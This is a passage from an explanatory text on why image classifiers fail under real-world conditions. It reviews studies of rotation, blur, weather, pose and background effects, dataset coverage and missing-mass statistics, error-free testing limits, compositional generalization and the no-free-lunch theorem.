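where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, moving the camera half a metre shifts a pole 10 metres away by 50 pixels and a sign 50 metres away by only 10. This difference is called parallax. The pole may now cover part of the sign, or uncover a part that the first photograph never recorded, and a warp cannot supply pixels that aren't there. A flat sign with nothing in front of it is an exception, because all of its visible surface was already in the first picture.

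Tests that rotate and shift photographs therefore cover a tilted or badly aimed camera, but not a new viewpoint on a solid object. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) reports one of the most thorough tests of this kind. Images were rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to roughly a tenth of their size. Each image was tested with either one random rotation and shift or all 775 combinations of 31 rotations, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. A ResNet-50 classifier got 76.0% of unaltered ImageNet photographs right. Its accuracy on altered ones was as follows:

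| Changes allowed | One random setting | Worst setting in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| Rotation | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| Both | 63.4% | 31.4% |

In the last column, an image counts as wrong if any setting causes an error. The middle column is a better estimate of accuracy for a camera that tilts at random, but it is probably still too low for a car, because a windscreen camera would rarely tilt by near 30 degrees.

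A classifier can get a rotated photograph wrong even when the rotation does not push the corners out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues placed images on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off, and trained a classifier on images with the same border. Its accuracy still fell from 73.6% to 46.6% under random changes and to 15.4% under the worst ones. They also found that the angles that cause errors do not form one continuous range, so a classifier may be right at 5 degrees, wrong at 8 and right again at 12.

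Pei and colleagues found errors at much smaller angles. VeriVis moves each rotated point to the nearest whole pixel, so the image changes only at certain angles. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, there are at most 95,496 such angles between −2 and 2 degrees. On average, roughly 5% to 27% of these angles changed an image's label, depending on the classifier. Rounding to whole pixels leaves jagged edges that a tilted camera would not produce, which may explain some of the label changes.

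### Why a shift of one pixel can matter

Most of the classifiers in these studies are convolutional networks. Such a network slides the same small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole image and records a response at each position. If the object moves three pixels to the right, so do the responses. Adding up all the responses should then give the same total wherever the object is, so many researchers long assumed that small shifts would not change a convolutional network's prediction.

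Moving an object can change the prediction because networks discard some responses to save computation, a step called downsampling. Suppose a filter gives a response of 1 where it finds a wheel and 0 everywhere else, and the network keeps only positions 2, 4 and 6. A wheel at position 4 gives kept responses of 0, 1 and 0, which add up to 1. If the wheel moves to position 5, all three kept responses are 0, so later layers receive no information about the wheel.

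A less sharply tuned filter avoids this. Suppose it responds with 1 at the wheel and 0.5 one position to either side. With the wheel at position 4, the kept responses are still 0, 1 and 0. At position 5 they are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the total is 1 in both cases. This is an example of the sampling theorem from signal processing, which requires at least two samples for each cycle of the finest detail in a signal.

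*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) points out that common networks don't follow the sampling theorem when they downsample an image. By its last layer, one of these networks, InceptionResNetV2, has downsampled the image by a factor of 60 in each direction, so its output is guaranteed to stay the same for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. Vision transformers, a newer design, also lack this guarantee for small shifts, because they usually cut the image into square patches, and a one-pixel shift moves some content from one patch into the next.

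Azulay and Weiss moved 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and checked whether the label changed. When they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and shifted it, the label changed for 11% to 29% of the images, depending on the network. When they instead cut a random square out of the photograph and moved the square by one pixel, which is closer to how the networks had been trained, the label changed for 5% to 14%. The lower figures are the better guide to normal use, but they are still high for a change that nobody can see. As in VeriVis, a change in the label doesn't show that the first label was correct.

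The same study also supports downsampling as the cause. Azulay and Weiss trained small classifiers on the output of each layer. Those using early layers changed their label in fewer than 5% of cases, and the rate rose with depth as the network discarded more responses. Blurring the responses before downsampling only partly helped.

### Dirty lenses and failing sensors

Damage to the camera falls outside the fault model, but the boundary is less clear for rain or dirt on a lens. These images can reasonably count as corner cases because the camera is intact, nobody meant to cause an error, and a person can often still tell what the picture shows. Atif and colleagues, however, group rain, ice, dirt and condensation with broken lenses and failed electronics as "visual camera failures".

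Their study altered stored pictures of traffic signs to imitate thirteen such failures in 103 configurations, including 36 patterns of dirt and 15 of broken glass. One classifier, MobileNetV2, got 96% of clean Italian signs right but only 74% with the most harmful dirt pattern. Ice was difficult even for classifiers trained on iced images, whose accuracy on the Italian signs was as low as 89%. Atif and colleagues explain that in some configurations the ice covers a large part of the sign. A person might not be able to read those signs either, so some of the remaining errors may not be due to a flaw in the classifier.

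The study does not weight the 103 configurations by how often they occur, so its results don't give an error rate for driving.

### Motion blur

If an object or the camera moves during the exposure, each pixel collects light from several parts of the scene. The result is an average along the path of the movement:

x′(u) = (1/n) × [x(u) + x(u − 1) + … + x(u − n + 1)]

Here n is the length of the path in pixels, which is the object's speed across the image multiplied by the exposure time. An object that crosses the image at 400 pixels a second with an exposure of 1/50 of a second smears over 8 pixels. In bright sun, the same camera might use an exposure of 1/1,000 of a second, which would reduce the smear to less than half a pixel.

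Suppose a black stroke in the number on a sign is 3 pixels wide, with a pixel value of 40 against a background of 200. After a smear of 8 pixels across the stroke, the darkest pixels average three dark values and five bright ones, giving (3 × 40 + 5 × 200)/8 = 140. The difference between stroke and background falls from 160 to 60. A filter that detects sharp edges will respond much more weakly, and if its response is below zero after the layer adds its constant, ReLU sets it to zero. The smear can also merge strokes that are close together, which may make a 3 look more like an 8.

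A camera that moves quickly towards an object produces zoom blur, in which points smear outwards from the centre of the image. The centre stays fairly sharp while the edges, where road signs often appear, blur the most.

### ImageNet-C, a common test for noise, blur and weather

Before 2019, researchers mostly tested noise, blur or weather with their own images and settings, which made their results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a shared test called ImageNet-C. It applies fifteen computer-generated corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five levels of severity, to make 75 altered versions of the set. The corruptions include noise of the kind found in low light, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, frost, fog, and changes in brightness and contrast. Where possible,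 the program varies the corruption between images, so each photograph has a different pattern of fog, for example.

Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for the two are not directly comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

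In this formula, E₁ to E₅ are the classifier's error rates at the five severities of one corruption, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. ResNet-50 scored 57% for brightness, 66% for fog, 78% for motion blur and 89% for frosted-glass blur. Its average over all fifteen corruptions was 76.7%.

By that average, ResNet-50's advantage over AlexNet was much smaller on corrupted images than on clean photographs, where it made only 55% as many errors (error rates of 23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich also compared how much each network's error rate rose from clean to corrupted images, and found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they were better at recognising objects in general.

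Noise is still a problem for some newer models. *SwordBench* (2026) applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP's accuracy fell visibly once one type of noise reached the third severity level and another reached the fourth. Only these two corruptions lowered accuracy consistently across versions of the network, so fog, blur and brightness may now be less of a problem, though the comparison covered only a few kinds of object.

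ImageNet-C gives every corruption and severity the same weight, however rare it is in practice. The corruptions also alter the picture without moving the object or the camera, so every photograph keeps its original viewpoint.

### Unusual poses

When a solid object turns, surfaces that were hidden come into view. A school bus on its side shows its roof or underside, and few photographs of school buses include either. Turning the object, unlike rotating a photograph of it, exposes parts and outlines that may never have appeared in the classifier's training images.

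In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how an object's pose affects classification, using 3D computer models of 30 familiar objects from traffic scenes, such as fire trucks and traffic lights. They first checked that the rendered images were realistic enough. Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83% of them when the objects stood in common poses, compared with 77% of real ImageNet photographs. Then they placed each object at random positions and angles against a plain background. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of the poses.

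This figure covers random poses, including buses upside down in the air and objects so far away that they are tiny. Each pose counts as much as a bus standing on the road. Nearly all buses on an actual street are upright, so the figure is not an error rate for real traffic. The experiment shows that the classifier had learned only a small part of the range of possible poses, which matters most in rare situations such as after a crash.

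In a second experiment, which is more relevant to normal use, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses the classifier had labelled correctly and changed one property at a time. For a typical object, the smallest rotation that caused an error was between 8 and 10 degrees, depending on the direction. A 5.4% change in the object's apparent size or a sideways move of two pixels could also cause an error. But the starting poses came from the random set, so many may have been unusual poses that the classifier had only just got right.

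Further results suggest that the objects' unfamiliar appearance caused the errors, rather than a weakness of one network. The classifier did much better across all poses on ball-shaped objects, which look similar from every side. Alcorn and colleagues also tested other networks on images that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with high confidence. AlexNet and ResNet-50, which had learned from the same photographs as Inception-v3, got more than 99% of these images wrong, and an object detector trained on a different collection of photographs got 75.5% wrong. They also recreated misclassified poses from real photographs on the internet, so the errors are not just a product of computer graphics.

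For the median object, accuracy in the random test differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between bright, medium and dark light. Accuracy was only around 3% to begin with, so poor light could not have lowered it much, and the small difference does not show that light is unimportant.

### Changed backgrounds and everyday rooms

A classifier may also rely on what surrounds an object. If every camel in the training set stands on sand and every cow on grass, the classifier may label a cow on a beach as a camel.

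ObjectNet (Barbu et al., 2019) uses real photographs to test how classifiers handle changes in background, rotation and viewpoint. Paid participants photographed household objects in their homes, following instructions in a phone app to vary the setting and angle. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, leading classifiers were about 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet.

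Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, questioned how much of this drop was due to pose and background. An ImageNet photograph typically shows one object close up, while an ObjectNet photograph often shows a cluttered room. A classifier that answers "chair" for a picture of a teapot on a table beside a chair may have recognised the chair correctly. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of 18,574 photographs and gave the classifiers only the contents of the box. Accuracy rose by about 10 to 15 points over the published results, and by 20 to 30 points when he ran both the full photographs and the boxed objects with his own code. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

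Even so, the classifiers remained well below their ImageNet accuracy, and Borji concluded that they still "suffer drastically" on ObjectNet. He also found that many of the photographs were hard for people, so not every remaining error is a corner case. The original figure of 40 to 45 points therefore overstates the effect of unusual poses and backgrounds. The exact amount is unknown because the photographs vary in several ways at once.

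Tests on photographs like these are still necessary, because a classifier's robustness to computer-made corruptions does not reliably predict its robustness to natural changes. Borji cites Taori and colleagues, who found this when they evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions.

*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) found that multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, were still systematically weak at classifying objects in unexpected combinations or surroundings. On questions about the colour of objects, most of the models were right only about 30% of the time. The benchmark uses images chosen to defy common sense, so these scores are lower than the models would reach on ordinary photographs. It does not test pose or lighting. Neither this benchmark nor the noise tests in *SwordBench* can show whether current models would still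 fail on Alcorn and colleagues' overturned buses.

### Several changes at once

Outside the laboratory, these changes usually occur together. As the light fades, noise increases, and the camera lengthens its exposure to compensate, which increases motion blur. Oncoming headlights then add glare to part of the picture.

Two changes can cause an error together even if neither does so alone, because each uses up part of the margin that separates the image from the other label. The two-pixel classifier from earlier gives the image (0.6, 0.4) a score of 0.3 and the label "A". Dimming the image to 70% brightness lowers the score to 0.06. A slight blur that mixes a quarter of each pixel into the other turns the original image into (0.55, 0.45), which scores 0.15. The label stays "A" in both cases. With both changes, the score is 0.7 × 0.65 − 0.5 = −0.045, and the label flips.

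Pei and colleagues tested MobileNet on combinations of smoothing, brightness changes and shifts. They found more violations than the product of the counts for the individual changes, and concluded that combinations bring out new errors. The conclusion is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. On average, MobileNet's label changed at 3.7 of the 9 smoothing settings and 23.2 of the 200 brightness settings, which multiply to about 86. But in about 860 of the 1,800 possible pairs, at least one of the two settings already changes the label by itself. The number of violations could therefore be far above 86 even if the two changes never made each other worse. A better test would count violations only in pairs where neither setting changes the label by itself.

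Adding 400 shifts to the 1,800 pairs in such a test makes 720,000 versions of a single photograph. MobileNet took 45 milliseconds per image when it processed them one by one, so the full set would take about nine hours. Testers can shorten this by processing images in batches, but each further condition, such as fog or rotation, multiplies the number of versions again.

### The 2016 Tesla crash

Many papers on this subject mention a 2016 crash in which a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a white truck, killing the Tesla's driver. Pei and colleagues attribute the crash to the system's failure to detect the truck against a bright sky with white clouds. Alcorn and colleagues give a similar account and suggest that the view may have been unlike anything in the training data.

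If the side of a truck has a pixel value of 0.90 and the sky behind it 0.95, the edge between them is faint. If the exposure is a little too long, both values reach the sensor's limit of 1 and the edge disappears.

These figures are only an illustration, though, and the crash is weaker evidence about image classifiers than its frequent appearance in papers suggests. Both papers mention it briefly as a reason for better testing, and neither reports examining the car's recordings or software. Autopilot's software has to find an object, judge its distance and decide whether to brake, while a human driver is supposed to keep watch. An error at any of these stages could have contributed to the crash. Failing to find a truck is also a different error from mislabeling it, so it is unclear how much a classifier was to blame.

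## Why a training set covers only a fraction of deployment conditions

A road scene can combine dusk, rain, a tilted camera and a sign half hidden by a branch, but a training set contains only some of these combinations. A training set's coverage is the share of deployment conditions it represents. Coverage is low partly because conditions combine in so many ways and partly because some of them are rare. People also collect images in particular places and at particular times, so a training set can lack a whole kind of condition. Collecting more images from the same source will capture more rare events but does little to add conditions that the source lacks. For example, a fleet of cars in a hot desert city will hardly ever film snow, however long it records.

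### Counting the combinations

Suppose that eight factors affect how a traffic sign looks in an image: light, weather, viewing angle, distance, blur, camera tilt, background, and how much of the sign is hidden. If we divide each factor into five levels, the number of possible conditions for one class of sign is

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 390,625

A training set with 1,000 images of that class can include at most 1,000 of these conditions, or 0.26%.

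*DeepXplore*, a paper on finding errors in neural networks, makes the same argument without a count, claiming that neither collected nor simulated test data can cover more than a "tiny fraction" of all corner cases. The claim is plausible, but any percentage depends on how finely we divide the factors. With three levels for each of the eight factors, there are only 6,561 conditions, and 1,000 images could include 15% of them. Some combinations also never occur, such as thick fog with hard noon shadows.

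The count also treats every condition as equally common. Some of the 390,625 combinations may never occur in use, so the importance of a combination missing from the training set depends on how often it occurs in deployment.

### Rare conditions and missing mass

If a condition appears in a share p of all images, and someone collects n images independently, the probability that none of them shows the condition is

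(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a condition appears in 1 of every 10,000 images, a random collection of 10,000 images has about a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 images, and even then the condition might appear only once or twice, which may be too few examples to learn from.

One such condition hardly affects a classifier's accuracy, but many of them together can. Suppose there are 1,000 conditions with this frequency, which together make up 10% of deployment. On average, about 368 of them will be missing from the 10,000 images, and these 368 make up 3.7% of use. Statisticians call this share the missing mass. Its expected value is

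E[M] = p₁(1 − p₁)ⁿ + p₂(1 − p₂)ⁿ + …

with one term for each possible condition.

To apply this formula to the 390,625 combinations, suppose the most common level of each factor occurs 60% of the time, the other four occur 10% of the time each, and the factors vary independently. A random set of 1,000 images then contains at most 0.26% of the combinations, but those combinations account for about 20% of the images in deployment. If the most common level of each factor occurs 90% of the time and the others 2.5% each, the combinations in 1,000 random images account for about 86%. The fraction of combinations in a training set is therefore a poor guide to how often new combinations will appear in deployment.

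Developers do not know the frequencies p₁, p₂ and so on, but they can estimate the missing mass without them. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking, is

M ≈ N₁/n

where N₁ is the number of conditions that appear exactly once in the sample. To see why this works, remove one image from the collection and ask whether its condition still appears among the rest. It is missing only if that image was the single example. The share of images that are single examples is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next image will show something new. In the example with 1,000 rare conditions, about 368 appear exactly once among the 10,000 images, which gives an estimate of 3.7%, as it should.

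The Good-Turing estimate needs a record of the condition in each image, and it assumes that the images are a random sample from the conditions of use. The second assumption fails for the dataset in *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026), which contains 107,407 stretches of ordinary city driving cut from dashcam videos on YouTube. Of its 10,538 places, 5,491 have only one stretch, so the estimate would be that 5,491/107,407, or about 5%, of further driving would come from a new place. But Alam and colleagues searched for videos by the names of towns and countries, which brings in new places more often than a random sample of drives would, so the 5% is not a usable estimate of what the dataset lacks.

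Missing mass also differs from an error rate because, as with the foggy sign, a classifier can be right about unseen conditions and wrong about familiar ones.

### Many frames from few drives

These calculations assume independent images, but many driving datasets consist of video, in which one frame looks almost the same as the next. Suppose fog occurs on 1% of drives and lasts for the whole drive. If 10,000 images come from 10,000 separate drives, fog is practically certain to appear. If they come from 100 drives with 100 frames each, the probability that fog is missing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

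*DrivIng* (2026), a dataset for self-driving research, has about 63,000 labelled frames from three continuous drives along the same 18-kilometre route, one by day, one at dusk and one at night. This design works well for comparing different light on the same road. But for anything that stays the same throughout a drive, such as the weather or the dirt on the lens, the dataset has at most three examples.

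Statisticians measure this loss with an effective sample size. If each drive supplies m frames, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's errors on two frames from the same drive, then

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If frames from the same drive have a correlation of 1, the 10,000 frames from 100 drives give an effective sample of 100 images. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample to about 917. The loss is smaller for conditions that change within a drive, such as the distance to a sign.

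### Where and when people record

Some conditions are missing because nobody recorded where or when they occur. Alam and colleagues listed about thirty driving datasets with a forward-facing camera, and many of them come from only a few places. KITTI contains six hours of daytime driving in Karlsruhe. The nuScenes recordings come from Boston and Singapore, and the Waymo Open Dataset comes from three cities in California and Arizona. Cityscapes covers 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, but only by day, outside winter and in good weather.

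Larger projects cover a much wider area. Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV covers 25 countries, and CROWD covers 238 countries and territories. Wide coverage can still be uneven. Ten countries supply 60% of the hours in CROWD, and the United States alone supplies 29%. New York accounts for 2,280 hours, more than twice as many as all of Africa.

People who compile a dataset also decide which scenes to leave out. Alam and colleagues wanted routine city driving, and widely shared dashcam clips contain far too many crashes to be typical. They therefore excluded crashes, near misses, emergency scenes, parades, rural roads and most motorways. The resulting dataset is closer to ordinary city driving, but it shows almost nothing of what a car meets at a crash site.

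*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a company report on a system that models driving scenes, give similar breakdowns of their driving data. The three sources count different things, so the shares in this table are only roughly comparable.

| Source | What it counts | Night | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWD | Uploaded videos | 10.9%, plus 3.4% with both day and night | 3.0% of hours from Africa |
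| *Data Scaling Laws* | Driving data | 9%, plus 7% at twilight | 5% on snow or ice |
| *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* | Real driving samples | 27.5% | 97.7% with few or no people |

The share of night driving differs by a factor of three between the last two rows. The invented classifier from the first section, which is right on 99% of day images and 60% of night images, would score about 95.5% on a test set with 9% night images and 88.3% on one with 27.5%. The right share depends on when and where the vehicles will drive. Crowded scenes make up only about one in forty of Xiaomi's driving samples, which matters to a developer who wants to recognise pedestrians in dense crowds, though even a small percentage of a large collection can be many images.

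Developers often cannot look up what share of a dataset's images show fog, snow or glare. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a review of methods and datasets for self-driving cars, found that several widely used datasets include night and rain, but fewer document fog, snow, glare or reflections from wet roads. Some of the others may contain these conditions without labels, which would make it hard to check how a classifier handles them.

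### What a test set from the same pool leaves out

A random test set can measure the overall effect of gaps in the training set. In the earlier example of 1,000 rare conditions, suppose the 10,000 training images and 2,500 test images are drawn independently from the conditions of use. About 3.7% of the test images, or 92 of them, will show conditions that are missing from the training set. Errors on these images lower test accuracy by about as much as such errors lower accuracy in use. But the developers can't tell which conditions are responsible, because most of the missing conditions have no test image and the rest usually have only one.

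Selection is harder to detect because the conditions missing from the training set are also missing from the test set. If nobody filmed snow, the test accuracy is the same whether or not the classifier works in snow. In *Data Scaling Laws*, the training, validation and test sets come from different places, which keeps near-copies of a street out of the test set. But all three sets have the same mix of light, road types and road surfaces. The researchers based this mix on real driving, so the test suits vehicles that drive in similar conditions but gives little information about a region where snow covers the roads for half the year.

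If a developer randomly puts 80% of a video's frames into the training set and 20% into the test set, about 96% of the test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. At ten frames a second, those neighbours are only a tenth of a second apart, so the test mostly measures how well the classifier recognises scenes it has already seen. Alam and colleagues provide ready-made splits that keep all the footage from one channel or place in the same set.

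Even a careful attempt to repeat a data collection can change the result. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new test set, ImageNetV2, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, although classifiers that did better on the old test generally still did better on the new one. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found that the new images were slightly harder than intended. Recht's team had chosen images partly by how many people agreed that each one showed its class, and these agreement rates were noisy because only a few people judged each image. After correcting for this, Engstrom's team could attribute only about 3.6 points of an average drop of 11.7 to other causes. The experiment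 is therefore weak evidence that classifiers had memorised the old test set, and better evidence that small differences in how people select images can lower a classifier's accuracy by several points.

In a much smaller-scale example, *WebSerial Vision Training for Microcontrollers*, Ellis (2026) trained a small network for a cheap camera board to tell a cup, a pen and an empty background apart. He repeated the experiment five times, with about 30 new images per class each time. Validation accuracy, measured on held-out images, averaged 95.6%. On live camera images, the classifier was right 98% of the time for the cup, 87% for the empty background and 83% for the pen. Ellis attributes the lower figures to changes in distance, angle and light.

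The explanation is reasonable, but the measurements are too few to support it firmly. Each run used three validation images per class, so the five runs had 45 in total, and an accuracy of 95.6% means two mistakes. Three more mistakes would have lowered validation accuracy to 88.9%, about the average of the live results. Elsewhere in the paper, Ellis gives a validation accuracy of 70% to 85% for 38 images per class, which is lower than most of the live results.

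Ellis also proposes closing the gap by narrowing the range of use. His classifiers are meant for one fixed camera, and he recommends collecting the training images at its location, in the same light. If a factory fixes the light, weather, camera angle, distance and background, only three of the eight factors still vary. That leaves 125 combinations, few enough to photograph them all. A car maker can narrow the range only partly, for example by restricting a function to motorways.

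### What an error-free test can prove

Suppose a classifier labels all n images in a test correctly. Its true error rate p may still be above zero, because the probability of passing such a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

since e⁻³ is about 0.05. This is the rule of three: if n independent tests produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 10,000 images, the limit is 0.03%, or one error in about 3,300 images. To support a claim of fewer than one error in a million, testers would need three million independent images without a single mistake.

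This limit on the error rate assumes that the tests are independent. If the 10,000 images are frames from 100 drives, and the classifier tends to get all of a drive's frames right or all of them wrong, the limit can be as high as 3/100, or 3%.

The limit also applies only to the distribution the test images came from. If all 10,000 images show daytime scenes and 30% of driving takes place at night, the overall error rate could still be as high as about 30%, because the classifier could be wrong on every night image.

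### Why a classifier may not need every combination

A classifier may still work in conditions that its training set does not cover. Someone who has seen cyclists in sunshine and cars in fog can usually recognise a cyclist in fog. If a classifier can combine what it has learned in a similar way, low coverage of the 390,625 conditions is much less of a problem.

Suppose the score for a class is a base value plus a separate contribution for each factor, so that fog lowers it by the same amount at every distance and in every light. One level of each factor can serve as the baseline, which leaves four contributions to learn per factor. The whole table of 390,625 scores then depends on only

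1 + 8 × 4 = 33

numbers. Without noise, 33 suitably chosen images would be enough to work them out.

A built-in invariance also reduces the number of conditions. If the classifier first cancels any uniform change in brightness, all five levels of that change become equivalent, and 78,125 combinations remain. But factors do not always act separately. In the two-pixel example of the previous section, dimming and blur multiplied each other's effect on the weighted sum, so a table of separate contributions would have given the wrong score.

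Many program faults depend on only one or two settings, so software testers often compromise by choosing trials that include every pair of levels from different factors at least once. The eight factors form 28 pairs, each with 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 700. Each image covers 28 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover them all. This is practical for real photographs, whereas VeriVis's method of trying every setting works only for digital changes to a stored picture.

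Datasets can lack some combinations of conditions even when covering them would be easy. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset for testing how corrupted video affects driving systems, starts from ten scenes: six urban, two rural, one on a freeway and one in a parking lot. All three night scenes are urban and cloudy. The dataset therefore covers five of the eight combinations of light (day or night) and place, although ten scenes would have been enough for all eight. The paper warns that night results apply only to cities.

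A dataset that was not planned to include every pair of conditions can miss some pairs because they are rare. If two conditions each occur in 1% of images and vary independently, they occur together in 1 image in 10,000. A random collection of 10,000 images then has about a 37% chance of containing no image with both.

A few dozen images that cover every pair of levels still leave out most of the 7,000 combinations of three. Whether a network handles the missing combinations correctly depends on what it has learned from the pairs.

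### Experiments on unseen combinations

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested whether convolutional networks can recognise a familiar object from a familiar angle when the training images never combined the two. For example, a network might see a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, and then have to identify a Thunderbird from the side.

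They arranged each dataset as a grid, with object categories as rows and viewpoints as columns. One dataset had photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six directions, and another had computer-generated street scenes with five car models viewed from five ranges of angles. They set aside one cell in every row and column for testing, then trained networks on different numbers of the remaining cells. The total number of training images stayed the same, so a network trained on more combinations had fewer images of each.

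Networks trained on more combinations were substantially better at the unseen ones, but somewhat worse on new images of the combinations they had been trained on. Accuracy on the unseen combinations still rose when Madan and colleagues trained on the nearest angles first and then added angles progressively farther away. This suggests that the improvement did not come only from bringing the training angles closer to the test angles.

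For the same reason, accuracy on an ordinary test set can be misleading. If a team replaces some of its many similar training images with more varied ones, accuracy on a test set that resembles the old images may fall even though the classifier handles new combinations better.

The task was to identify both the object and its viewpoint. Two separate networks, one for each, did much better on unseen combinations than a single network that did both, even when the separate networks had far fewer neurons. Madan and colleagues attribute this to specialised neurons, because a network that only identifies the object can have more neurons that respond to one kind of car from any direction. This is encouraging for ordinary classifiers, which usually identify only the object. However, the main accuracy figure combined both tasks, and accuracy on each task alone did not rise at every step.

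*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) extended this work to pairs of properties such as shape and colour. Training on more values of each property and more combinations improved accuracy on unseen combinations, but training on more images of the same combinations did not.

They also proved a result about the numbers a network computes for an image just before it chooses a label. If these numbers are always the sum of one part for each property, the network can work out an unseen combination from others:

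(cyclist, fog) = (car, fog) + (cyclist, sun) − (car, sun)

Under this condition, two combinations for each value are enough for perfect accuracy on all the rest. With ten values for each of two properties, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. When Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP and other existing networks trained on large image collections, accuracy on unseen combinations was better than chance but far from perfect. They had deliberately made the task easy. For example, when they trained their own networks, they kept the version that scored best on the unseen combinations, which a developer could not do in practice. Their results may therefore be better than a real project would achieve.

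*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves the converse. Networks that choose a label using weighted sums of these numbers can be reliably accurate on unseen combinations only if they have the separate, additive structure, with different properties stored in nearly independent directions. CLIP and a similar network, SigLIP, have this structure to some degree, and accuracy on new combinations was higher where the structure was stronger.

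Network design can also help. Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models and concluded that general-purpose designs lack the inductive biases needed for unseen combinations. An inductive bias is an assumption that a learning method uses to choose among the functions that fit its training data. Their own design, which builds in invariance to properties irrelevant to the current question, improved accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines. It increased the number of weights by 16%, compared with 600% for a design that keeps every property fully separate.

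Most of these experiments test new combinations of levels that each appeared in training. Madan and colleagues also tested viewpoints outside the training range. They trained networks on cars seen from front to side, then tested them on cars seen from side to back. Training on more combinations helped there too. But a car seen from behind still has wheels, windows and a familiar outline, while snow on a sign may share much less with anything in a training set from a warm country. No training image would have fixed the contribution of snow in the table of 33 numbers, and it could not be calculated by adding up the other contributions.

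Selection is therefore a more serious cause of low coverage than the number of combinations, because it can remove every image at one level of a factor. The classifier's behavior at that level then depends on its inductive bias. *How Can Deep Neural Networks Fail Even With Global Optima?* (Guan, 2024) constructs networks that fit every training point perfectly but give useless answers almost everywhere else.

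## What the no-free-lunch theorem says about a perfect classifier

Low coverage makes errors likely, but it does not prove that every classifier must make them. Researchers who study wrong predictions often assume that errors are unavoidable, though their reasons differ. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, hold that randomness in deep learning practically rules out 100% accuracy, even on the training images. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, write that developers can reduce misclassifications on very complex problems but cannot eliminate them. Ouyang and colleagues add that nobody can generate every real-world corner case for training.

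The no-free-lunch theorem proves that no learning method is best on all problems. This result seems to confirm the expectation above, but it implies neither that no classifier can be perfect nor that failures in use are unavoidable.

The argument confuses learners with classifiers. The theorem is about learners, which take a training set and return a classifier. A classifier takes an image and returns a label. The two are easy to confuse. *Known Operator Learning and Hybrid Machine Learning in Medical Imaging* (2021), a review, summarizes the theorem as meaning that there is generally no "best" classifier, although its formula compares two learning algorithms.

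### Four images, two of them unseen

Suppose only four images exist: a 50 sign by day, an 80 sign by day, and the same two signs at night. The training set contains the two day images with their correct labels. A learner that assumes nothing about signs cannot rule out any of the four possible pairs of labels for the night images. The table shows how many errors three classifiers make on the night images. All three label the day images correctly.

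| True labels of the night images (50 sign, 80 sign) | Reads the number | Always "80" at night | Swaps the labels at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50", "80" | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| "80", "80" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "50", "50" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "80", "50" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any other rule, including a coin toss, also averages one error in two, because each night image has the label "50" in two rows and "80" in the other two. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2022) uses an example of the same size.

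Only the top row describes real speed limit signs. In each of the other rows, at least one sign changes its meaning after dark.

### Wolpert's averaging theorem

David Wolpert proved the general version in 1996, in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. He measured off-training-set error, which counts only errors on inputs outside the training set, because a learner can get the training inputs right by memorising them. For photographs this hardly differs from the usual error rate, since a camera almost never records exactly the same pixels twice.

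For any two learners A and B and any training set d, the theorem is

average over f of E_A(f, d) = average over f of E_B(f, d)

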